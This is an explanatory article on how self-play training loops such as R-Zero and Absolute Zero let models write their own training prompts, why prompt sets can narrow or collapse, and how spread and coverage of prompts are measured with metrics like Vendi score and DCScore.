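# Keeping behavioral coverage when models generate their own training prompts

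## How a model comes to write its own training prompts

A large language model first learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further on prompts, which are questions, instructions or small programming tasks that the model attempts, and they reinforce the good attempts. People used to write nearly all of these prompts, but that work is slow and expensive. Since about 2022, researchers have given more and more of it to language models, including, in some systems, the model being trained.

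This arrangement is often called self-play, which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. Their survey covers 1,250 papers on all kinds of self-improvement. Even in the part of the collection least skewed toward recent work, the number of papers rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Much of this literature raises the concern that a model that sets its own exercises might settle into the same few kinds, and that the people running the training might not notice.

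### Prompts, tasks and coverage

For someone learning to drive, the *task space* is every driving situation they should be able to handle, described by features somebody has chosen, such as the type of road, the weather and the traffic. The *prompt set* is the situations that come up in one stretch of lessons. *Behavioral coverage* is how much of the wanted range of driving those lessons call for. If forty lessons take place on forty different streets, but every street is quiet and dry, coverage is poor because the learner has never braked on ice or joined a motorway.

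The choice of features can determine whether repetition is detected. An instructor who described those forty lessons only by street name would find no repetition, even though all forty covered the same type of road in the same weather.

*Narrowing* is the concentration of a prompt set on fewer kinds of task as training goes on. Some papers call it diversity collapse or curriculum collapse. It is easy to confuse with a loss of variety in the answers, but either can happen without the other. A language model might give ten different answers to the same question while every question in its prompt set is about probability. It might also have a prompt set of a thousand very different questions and answer each one the same way every time.

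*Performance collapse* is a fall in the trained model's accuracy after early gains, and it can happen with or without narrowing. Similarly, a learner driver who practices on a wide variety of roads can still get worse, for instance because the instructor keeps giving wrong advice.

### From seed tasks to trained task-writers

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began *Self-Instruct* with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written by hand. At each step, their program drew eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two by the model, and showed them as examples to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 wrote similar new instructions, then an input and an output for each. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by the longest sequence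 of words that two texts share in the same order. The process ran until the pool held about 52,000 instructions.

Training GPT-3 on this material raised its score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations. But when one of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 200 items, they judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task and only 54% of the items had a sound instruction, input and output.

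Wang and colleagues also measured variety by identifying the main verb of each instruction and its object. The 20 most common verbs, with their four most common objects each, accounted for only 14% of the set. This is decent evidence of breadth, but it only measures wording, and two instructions with different verbs can require much the same work.

They also found that GPT-3 favored one class when it wrote inputs for a classification task. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote sentences without any. Their remedy was to have the model list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) applied a similar idea to whole instructions, removing duplicate topics and then having the model write instructions to fit a specified topic and type. In both cases,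 people decided that certain categories should be covered, and the model wrote the examples for them.

In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 generated the pool of tasks, the researchers filtered it, and training began only afterward. The pool could therefore reflect GPT-3's tendencies, but training could not strengthen them while GPT-3 was still writing tasks.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, connected the two halves. In their system one model plays two roles. As *proposer* it writes tasks, and as *solver* it attempts them. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, updates the model in both roles. The tasks are puzzles about short Python programs, and each concerns a program, an input and the resulting output:

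- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that also fits the pairs it has not seen.

A Python interpreter supplies the correct answers by running the code. It also serves as a *validity gate*, a check that admits only well-posed tasks to training. The program has to run without error, avoid a list of risky packages and give the same output on two runs. The researchers supplied only one starting example, a function that returns its input.

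In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer's reward for a task is one minus the solver's average success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is 0.875 if the solver succeeds on one attempt in eight, and 0.125 if it succeeds on seven in eight. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty.

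The proposer of deduction and abduction tasks sees a few randomly chosen past tasks and is told to write something different. The researchers hoped this would give "broader coverage of the task space," though the model may not follow the instruction. Each training batch is also divided equally among the three puzzle types, so no type can vanish from the curriculum, whatever the rewards. This guarantees coverage only at the level of those three very broad types.

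This procedure raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on outside coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. But it needs an interpreter to check the answers, and much of what people want from language models can't be checked that way. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement for mathematics by using the majority vote among the solver's own answers as the answer key.

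### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model. One becomes the proposer (the "Challenger" in the original) and the other the solver. Each *round* trains the proposer and then the solver. Keeping the two models separate helped. When Huang and colleagues made a single model play both roles, its average mathematics score peaked at 47.3 after one round and fell to 45.6 by the third, while the two-model version was still improving and reached 49.1.

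The round starts with the proposer writing questions. The proposer is told to act as a writer of competition mathematics problems and produce one new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The prompt is the same every time and does not include the proposer's earlier questions, so the questions differ only because of randomness in how the model picks its words.

The solver, frozen for now, answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the provisional label, though no one checks that it is correct. The share of the ten answers that agree with the label is the *self-consistency*, written *s*. If six of the ten answers are 42, *s* is 0.6.

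From this number the program computes a reward for the proposer:

reward = 1 − 2·|*s* − ½| − (size of the question's cluster ÷ size of the batch)

Any score below zero counts as zero, and so does the score of any question in the wrong format. The first part equals twice the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, so it is largest when exactly half the answers agree and shrinks toward zero as the solver's answers become unanimous or completely scattered.

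The last part is a penalty for repetition. The program compares every pair of questions in the batch using BLEU, a score for shared short runs of words, originally designed for grading machine translation. It then groups questions with similar wording. The penalty grows with the size of the group, and a question in a group by itself still receives the smallest penalty.

Suppose six of ten answers agree and the question belongs to a cluster of 4 in a batch of 16. The difficulty part is 0.8 and the penalty is 4/16 = 0.25, so the proposer's reward is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55.

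Later accounts of R-Zero give a slightly different formula. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the first part as min(*s*, 1 − *s*), without the doubling. With this formula, the same question earns 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. It still peaks at the same value of *s*, but the penalty counts twice as much relative to difficulty, which could change which of two questions scores higher. In the table, the penalty stays at 0.25 and the number of agreeing answers varies.

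| Agreeing answers out of 10 | Reward as Huang and colleagues define it | Reward as Li and colleagues restate it | Within R-Zero's difficulty window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −0.15 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.05 | No |

The penalty is also smaller in practice than a batch of 16 suggests. Huang and colleagues list a batch size of 128 for proposer training, and at that size a cluster of four receives a penalty of about 0.03. The penalty becomes large only when near-copies make up a good part of the batch.

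The rewards then update the proposer through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one prompt and scores each one, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's spread. Outputs that score above the average become more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference version of itself. GRPO doesn't need the second network, about the same size as the model, that an older method called PPO used to estimate the average.

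For the proposer, the outputs in a group are questions written from the same prompt. Training makes a question more likely if it receives a higher reward than the others in its group, even if it isn't good in any absolute sense. After five such training steps, the proposer is frozen in turn and writes a pool of 8,000 candidate questions.

In R-Zero, the solver answers each candidate question ten times, and the program keeps the question only if three to seven of the answers match the most common one. This range is R-Zero's *difficulty window*. The limits vary between systems. Li and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.8 as an example for *R-Diverse*, their modification of the loop, which would keep a question with eight matching answers that R-Zero would discard.

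A window is used partly because GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for the same question. During its own training, the solver writes five answers to each question and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. If all five match or none do, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If three match, the average is 0.6, so those three score 0.4 above it and the other two score 0.6 below, and the model can learn from the differences.

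Huang and colleagues add a theoretical argument drawn from earlier work on difficulty filtering. Let *p* be the solver's chance of success on a question. By a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the current solver is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²) from an ideal one, where β is a fixed setting of the training objective. This lower bound is largest at *p* = ½, so it shows that an evenly split question leaves room to learn, but it doesn't rule out learning from a lopsided one. R-Zero also has to use agreement with the majority in place of *p*, which is unknown, and a solver can split its votes because a question is hard or because it makes no sense. The researchers partly recognize this problem and treat the lower limit of the window as a rough screen against ambiguous questions.

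The solver then trains for 15 steps on the filtered questions, with the majority answers as targets. The next round uses the improved solver to measure how difficult questions are.

The majority answer is often wrong. Huang and colleagues checked the labels with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, which judged 79% of them correct in the first round and 63% in the third. The solver still improved over those three rounds, and the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on self-written questions of any kind accounts for less than half of that gain. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the score only to 44.4, while one full round with a trained proposer raised it to 48.1. Training the proposer therefore helps the solver, at least at first, which is why the design has spread.

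### What the reward leaves unspecified

Other groups soon applied the same loop beyond mathematics. *Agent0* (2025) pairs the proposer with a solver that can use tools, and adds the frequency of tool use to a reward based on self-consistency. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching, and *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools. *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that evolves alongside the proposer and solver. Difficulty for the current solver is also a central part of the proposer's reward in *Agent0*, *Dr. Zero* and *Tool-R0*, so R-Zero's treatment of variety is relevant beyond competition mathematics.

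R-Zero's reward has two parts. The first rewards disagreement among the solver's answers to a single question, so a proposer could collect it in full with a thousand questions of one type, provided the solver's answers to each one stayed split. The second, a repetition penalty, is the only part that measures variety among the questions. It checks for shared wording within one batch, so a question that closely copies one from an earlier batch gets no extra penalty.

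A batch of 128 algebra questions would earn the same reward as a batch of 128 questions spanning algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and calculus, if every question split the solver's answers evenly and no two in a batch were close in wording. If the solver usually gave consistent answers to geometry questions, they would earn less than algebra questions, and GRPO would make them rarer. The penalty would counter this only if the extra algebra questions began to share their phrasing.

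The subjects appear only in the proposer's prompt, which mentions eight fields of mathematics and adds that the problem may come from any other. These are suggestions, and a proposer that ignores most of them loses no reward. Huang and colleagues tried removing the prompt's restriction to mathematics, so that the proposer could also write commonsense and logic questions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the solver's scores on three general reasoning benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points. With the 4-billion-parameter model, one score rose and two fell. These scores don't measure how broad a mixture of questions the proposer wrote once training had begun to reward some questions over others.

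The loop also has no other source of direction. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that proposing, solving and verifying all draw on the same pretrained weights, and that most current self-play systems take in no information from outside those weights. One exception is SPICE, which *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes as building its tasks from a large collection of documents. In R-Zero, Li and colleagues found that repetition rose from round to round even as the repetition penalty fell.

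None of this proves that a self-written prompt set must narrow. The base model may already tend to write a broad range of questions. The proposer also gets less reward for a kind of question once the solver masters it, which could push it toward other kinds. But it could instead write harder questions of the same kind, such as harder algebra. The reward doesn't specify which parts of the task space the questions should cover, and it remains unclear whether a proposer trained this way will keep covering them anyway.

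## Why repeated sampling misses rare kinds of task

A prompt set can be narrow even before the proposer is trained on any reward. R-Zero's proposer, for instance, writes each question from the same instruction without seeing the others. Adding "diverse" to the instruction may change which questions are likely, but every question is still a separate draw from the same probabilities, so the likely ones keep coming up. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) illustrates this with a question that asks for names. When a model answers it repeatedly, a few names appear very often and most never appear.

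### An example with 100 types of task

Suppose a task space contains 100 types of task, and ten equally common types make up 90% of the prompts a model writes. Each of those ten has a probability of 0.09. The other ninety split the remaining 10% equally, so each has a probability of about 0.0011, or 1 in 900.

If a type has probability *p*, a single prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Each rare type has probability 1/900, so 1,000 prompts all miss it with probability (1 − 1/900)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.33. On average, a set of 1,000 prompts therefore misses about 30 of the 90 rare types.

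| Prompts written | Rare types absent, on average | Prompts per rare type | Prompts per common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 180 |
| 8,000 | 0.01 | 8.9 | 720 |

Sampling more prompts makes the missing types appear but doesn't raise their share of the set. With 8,000 prompts, the size of the pool R-Zero's proposer writes in each round, every type will almost certainly appear, so a check that only looked for the presence of each type would find full coverage. The rare types together would still make up 10% of the set, and the solver would still get 81 times as much practice on each common type as on each rare one.

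Changing the probabilities would cover the rare types with far fewer prompts. If the model wrote all 100 types equally often, 1,000 prompts would give each type about ten, and the chance of missing even one type would be less than 1%. With the original probabilities, the model would need to write 9,000 prompts to average ten for each rare type, and 8,100 of those would go to the ten common types.

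*Simulate to Generalize* (2026) takes this approach to tasks for agents that call software functions. Its sampling favors functions that have come up less often, and the paper credits this with near-complete coverage of the available functions. But the method only balances categories that somebody has listed. Tasks that combined several apps remained relatively scarce, and were even scarcer among those that a teacher agent completed.

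### Post-training and repetitive answers

How uneven a real model's probabilities are depends partly on its *post-training*, the training that follows the initial stage of predicting text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from every stage. They studied 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, from three lineages that start from the same base model:

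- The Think lineage begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Here the examples are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, comes next, followed by reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct lineage goes through the same three stages with data from a wider range of sources. Its fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model.
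- The RL-Zero lineage applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code and creative writing. The main measure of how much the answers vary in meaning is the average distance between their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

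| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two lineages with all three stages end with nearly the same variety, but they lose it at different points. Karouzos and colleagues link the large early drop in Think to its use of only two teachers. Fine-tuning on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the variety the Think model had lost, which supports this explanation. But the lineages differ in several ways, and nobody varied the number of teachers on its own.

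They also compared variety in wording, variety in meaning, whether answers contradict each other, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers. On a story-writing task, the Think lineage's wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding score, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The models were using more varied language to tell more similar stories. If a proposer did the same with questions, a penalty on shared wording like R-Zero's would largely miss the similarity.

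Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. The figure was 57–64% on mathematics and below 10% on one of the two coding benchmarks. Making the Think models answer without their reasoning step lowered accuracy but didn't restore the variety.

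All of these figures describe answers to a fixed prompt, and none of the 15 tasks involves writing training tasks. But a problem written by a proposer is also an answer to a prompt, so the same patterns could well appear there. How strongly they appear will depend on the starting model. R-Zero starts with base models, which were the most varied in this study, while a developer who uses an ordinary chat model as the proposer starts with one that has already lost much of its variety.

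Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, studied a setting closer to a proposer's. They designed 22 generation tasks, each with many valid answers that a program can check, and sampled 100 outputs per task from models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They counted the distinct valid outputs, and they recommend this count, which they call the yield, as a measure for generating synthetic data.

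Given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time, but many were repeats. The Gemma and Qwen models averaged only 5 or 6 distinct valid outputs out of 100, and the Llama model 24. The base models repeated themselves less, but less than 20% of their outputs were valid. When three examples were added to the description, the base models averaged 44 distinct valid outputs out of 100, and the instruction-tuned models 21. This is a point in favor of the older method in *Self-Instruct*, which also prompted its model with examples.

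Spectrum Tuning aims for both validity and variety by training a base model on descriptions, each paired with many different outputs in random order. This rewards the model for spreading its probability over all the outputs that fit. The average yield from a description alone rose to 37. However, Sorensen and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so two outputs of the same kind with slightly different wording count as two, and the yields are upper limits on the number of kinds.

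### Generating a dataset from a description

Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026), in *Invent a Dataset*, tested generation without seed examples. They gave five frontier models a short description of a dataset, such as medical questions with answers, and requested between 200 and 20,000 items. All the authors work at Adaption, the company that makes the Invent API, which scored higher than all five models on diversity and quality. At 20,000 items, its diversity score was 37% above that of its closest rival. However, it scored lower than three of the five models on relevance to the request, so some of the extra variety may come from off-topic items.

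The results for the other models are less exposed to this conflict of interest, and they fit the sampling account well. When a model wrote one item per request, as R-Zero's proposer does, diversity was close to zero, with scores of 0.03 or less for every model in that comparison. Diversity generally improved as the model wrote more items per request. This makes sense because a model can see the earlier items in the reply it is writing but not the items from other requests.

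Even with the largest batches the models could manage, between 6% and 19% of the prompts in random samples of 2,000 were exact copies of others. These figures don't include near-copies. Singh and colleagues print sample questions from Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 that include one from each model about how doctors diagnose hypertension, worded differently.

The researchers conclude that frontier models repeat themselves more as a dataset grows, but their evidence is mixed. As the dataset grew from 2,000 to 20,000 items, the embedding-based score fell by 15% for Claude Opus 5 and by 7–8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, but barely changed for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rate of exact copies rose clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 and fell slightly for the other three models. Independent draws from fixed probabilities would produce no trend, since every comparison uses a sample of the same size. One possible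 reason for the declines is that a larger dataset takes more separate requests, and each request starts again with the items the model is most likely to produce.

### When the next model learns from the sample

In all of these cases the model's probabilities stay fixed, so a type missing from one set of prompts may turn up in the next. Missing types are a bigger problem if a new model learns its probabilities from the previous model's output. In the simplest version, the new model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training set. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) point out in *Lost in Retraining* that a type absent once then has a probability of zero and never comes back.

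In the example with 100 types and 1,000 prompts per round, about 30 of the 90 rare types are gone after one round, 45 after two, 64 after five and 74 after ten. This happens even without any preference for the common types. Averaged over many runs, each type's share stays the same, so the rare types together still make up about 10% of the prompts, but fewer and fewer of them remain in any one run. If the process ran long enough, only one type would be left, and each type's chance of being that one equals its share at the start.

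This is the simplest form of *model collapse*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses rare events, from a late stage, in which its outputs vary little and hardly resemble the original data. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Performance deteriorated over the generations, but the damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation.

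The models in the experiment of Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations, so rare text was at a disadvantage from the start. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, in a theoretical model of such loops, sampling that favors likely outputs drives the probability of all but one output toward zero. The experiment of Shumailov and colleagues was mild in another respect, because its models continued passages of real text. People had in effect chosen the topics, whereas a proposer has to choose its own.

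### How much real data is enough

The main reply to this work is that the old data can be kept. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The larger size of the accumulated dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because replacing the data with an equally large synthetic set still made the models worse, though more slowly.

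But a stable average error can hide the loss of rare things. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. This is their most relevant result for coverage.

Later studies have tried to find how little real data is enough, and their answers seem to conflict. Jangjoo and colleagues (*Physical Review Letters*, 2026) show that in some simple statistical models, a single outside data point per round can prevent collapse, however much synthetic data accompanies it. Marsili calls the process they studied "simple and stylised" in a statement from ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where he works.

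Avoiding total collapse is also a much weaker goal than coverage. If one prompt in each round came from outside, with each of the 100 types equally likely, any particular type would come back about once in 100 rounds, and R-Zero's main experiments lasted only a few rounds.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied the repeated estimation of a bell-shaped distribution from an accumulating pool in which no one can tell real data from synthetic. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the real share of each new batch, multiplied by that batch's weight in the whole pool, adds up to infinity over all rounds. Any constant share of real data satisfies this condition. With batches of equal size, so does a share that shrinks like 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, but a share that shrinks like 1/√*t* does not. Even when the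 estimates converge, they do so more slowly once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough and that the effective amount of human data needed is greater than earlier work implied. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that in a regression problem, as little as one synthetic item per 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving performance.

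Much of this disagreement comes from defining collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* defines it as extra data no longer helping. A model could meet the second definition without meeting the first. Neither definition involves counting which kinds of output survive.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tracked a particular kind of output and found that even a count of it can mislead. They retrained image generators for six rounds on fixed quotas of real and synthetic pictures of clothing. At the end, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise in the recycled images had caused other items to be classified as bags and made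 the actual bags less typical. Similarly, the number of "geometry" questions in a prompt set could hold steady while more and more of them are algebra questions that mention a triangle.

### Web text and self-written prompts

Most of this research concerns models that learn to imitate text, including text from earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) applies the same description to repeated fine-tuning of a pretrained model. A loop that writes prompts differs from both because its models don't usually learn by imitating the prompts. In R-Zero, for example, the solver learns to answer the prompts and the proposer learns from rewards.

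If no geometry question appears in one round, the probability that R-Zero's proposer writes one doesn't drop to zero. The proposer keeps its weights, including whatever it learned about geometry in pretraining, and may write a geometry question in the next round. The figures of 30, 45 and 64 lost types therefore don't apply directly to R-Zero. The rewards could still make geometry rarer, but the missing sample would not be the cause.

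The prompt-writing loop is more exposed in other ways. People keep adding text to the web, so a new crawl includes some new human writing without anyone planning for it. R-Zero receives no new human questions after it starts, and its solver trains on a newly written pool each round, which is closer to replacing data than accumulating it. *Self-Instruct* was better protected because people had written most of the examples in its prompts.

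*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that if successive rounds of self-improvement change a language model less and less, and the growth in the spread of its outputs doesn't speed up, the amount it can learn per round never increases. New outside data breaks the first condition, and the amount can then rise again. The proof assumes that the model fits its data perfectly in every round. It also assumes that the changes shrink, so whether they do in a particular loop has to be measured.

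## How coverage is measured

Checking whether a prompt set is narrowing requires measuring its variety, as either spread or coverage. *Spread* is how much the prompts differ from one another, and measuring it requires only the prompts. *Coverage* is how much of a stated target the prompts reach, so measuring it also requires a description of what they should include.

A set of prompts can be more spread out than another and still cover fewer kinds of task. Suppose a task space has eleven kinds of task arranged in a line from 0 to 10, with similar kinds next to each other. One set of 110 prompts contains ten of each kind. Another contains 55 prompts of kind 0 and 55 of kind 10. The average distance between two prompts is about 3.7 in the even set and 5.0 in the split one, even though the split set covers only two of the eleven kinds.

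Most published measures of diversity measure spread, partly because they don't require a defined target. The lack of a target is a drawback when models write their own prompts. If a proposer drifted from mathematics into riddles and trivia, the spread of its questions could rise while their coverage of mathematics fell.

### Shared words and distances between embeddings

The simplest measures compare wording. Self-BLEU scores each prompt for the short runs of words it shares with the others and averages the results, so a high value means a repetitive set. Distinct-n divides the number of different runs of *n* words by the total number of runs. R-Zero's repetition penalty and the filter in *Self-Instruct* also compare wording.

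Word-level measures take little compute, but they don't capture meaning. "A farmer has 12 sheep and buys 5 more. How many now?" and "Five passengers joined the dozen already aboard. What was the total?" have almost no words in common, yet both require adding 12 and 5. "How many ways can eight people sit in a row?" and "How many ways can eight people sit in a circle?" differ by one word but require different reasoning. Word-level scores can therefore look good while the range of problems in a prompt set narrows, as has happened in self-play training.

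A common way to test diversity measures makes this weakness hard to notice. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 models write datasets at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is. They then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets in order of temperature. Distinct-n had rank correlations with temperature of 0.97 to 0.99, about as high as those of much more elaborate measures. But temperature directly affects word choice, so this is an easy test for a measure that counts words, and it gives little evidence about whether the measure would detect a missing kind of task.

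Embedding measures compare prompts by the distance between their embeddings instead of by shared words. The most common is the average distance between all pairs of prompts. Two wordings of the same question usually have similar embeddings, so paraphrasing raises this score less than it raises Distinct-n. However, an embedding mixes topic, style and length, and two questions on different topics may still require the same skill. As with the split set above, two tight groups of prompts far apart can also have a higher average than prompts spread evenly.

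The *novelty rate* is the share of new prompts whose nearest earlier prompt is farther away than some threshold. If 150 of 1,000 new prompts have no close neighbor, the rate is 15%. Because it compares rounds with one another, it would detect a question copied from an earlier batch, which R-Zero's penalty does not detect. The rate tends to fall as the store of earlier prompts grows, because a new prompt is more likely to be close to one of them, and nonsense prompts can keep it high.

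Nonsense can make a model's output look diverse. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs for 108 loosely specified tasks. The base version of Llama 3.1 appeared the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs were valid. The researchers therefore ran every program on a set of test inputs. They counted a program as valid if it always returned a result without an error, and two valid programs as the same if all their outputs matched.

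Counting only valid programs toward diversity reversed the ranking. Models tuned on human preferences scored higher than base models, mainly because many more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, the tuned models' output was less varied. These programs are answers rather than training prompts, but ill-posed questions from a proposer could inflate an embedding score in the same way that invalid programs do.

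### The effective number of prompts

An average distance is hard to interpret on its own. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, is easier to read because it estimates how many completely different prompts would be equivalent to the set. For *n* prompts, the calculation has three steps:

1. Fill an *n* × *n* table with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.
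2. Divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues. These are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set divides among independent directions of variation.
3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ λ ln λ, and raise *e* to that power.

Suppose a set has three prompts, two identical and one unrelated. The rows of its similarity table are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). When the table is divided by 3, its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is (2/3) × 0.405 + (1/3) × 1.099 = 0.637, so the score is *e* to the power 0.637, or about 1.89. The score is below 2, the number of different prompts, because one of them makes up two thirds of the set.

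Zhu and colleagues' DCScore also estimates an effective number. It treats each prompt as its own category and calculates how confidently a classifier could assign the prompt to that category. For each prompt, it divides exp(similarity to itself/τ) by the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over all the prompts, including itself. The score is the sum of these results. The setting τ controls how sharply the classifier distinguishes similar prompts. The table applies both formulas to sets of three.

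| Three prompts | Vendi score | DCScore, τ = 0.1 | DCScore, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Two with similarity 0.5, one unrelated to both | 2.75 | 2.99 | 1.59 |
| All unrelated | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.73 |

Zhu and colleagues state that DCScore equals *n* when all *n* samples are distinct. With similarities between 0 and 1, this is nearly true for small τ but not for τ = 1, where three unrelated prompts score 1.73 instead of 3. A DCScore is therefore meaningful only when its τ is also reported.

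The two scores also differ in how they treat imbalance. A set of 100 prompts with 99 copies of one question and one unrelated question has a Vendi score of about 1.06. Its DCScore with τ = 0.1 is almost 2, the same as for an even split between the two questions. DCScore in this form estimates how many kinds of prompt are present, so a prompt set could narrow heavily toward one kind with almost no change in the score.

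The main argument for DCScore is speed. The Vendi score requires finding eigenvalues, which takes time proportional to *n*³ for a general similarity table, while DCScore's summation takes time proportional to *n*². With one common similarity function, Zhu and colleagues measured about 449 seconds for the Vendi score and 117 for DCScore on 64,000 short texts. With the simplest similarity function, a shortcut makes the Vendi score faster. At 8,000 texts, the size of R-Zero's candidate pool, both took 10 to 13 seconds in every case they timed, so speed is not much of a reason to choose one over the other at that size.

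G-Vendi applies the Vendi idea to gradients. A gradient lists how each of a model's weights would change if the model trained on a particular example. Two questions that are worded differently but teach the same thing should push the weights in similar directions, so G-Vendi measures variety in what the examples would teach. A related method, Prismatic Synthesis, generates new examples for regions of gradient space that have few. But the gradients come from one version of one model, and *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes such measures hard to transfer to other models. In self-play, the solver changes every round, so anyone comparing rounds would have to compute all the gradients with the same frozen model.

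All three scores measure how varied the prompts are. A Vendi score of 40 doesn't show which 40 kinds of prompts are present, and it could stay at 40 even if riddles replaced geometry problems.

### Occupied cells and active features

To measure coverage, researchers list the places a prompt could fall and count how many contain at least one prompt from the set. One way to make the list is to divide an embedding space into clusters, as Prism does, or into grid cells.

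In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) measured coverage by counting the grid cells that each training set occupied. To build the grid, they computed embeddings for a pool of about 2 million instructions, projected them onto a plane with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep neighbors together, and divided the plane into 500 × 500 cells. Each training set contained 20,000 instructions, so it could occupy at most 8% of the 250,000 cells. The percentage occupied depends on the cell size, so the count is useful only for comparing sets on the same grid. The projection also distorts distances, and equal areas on the plane may not contain equally varied tasks.

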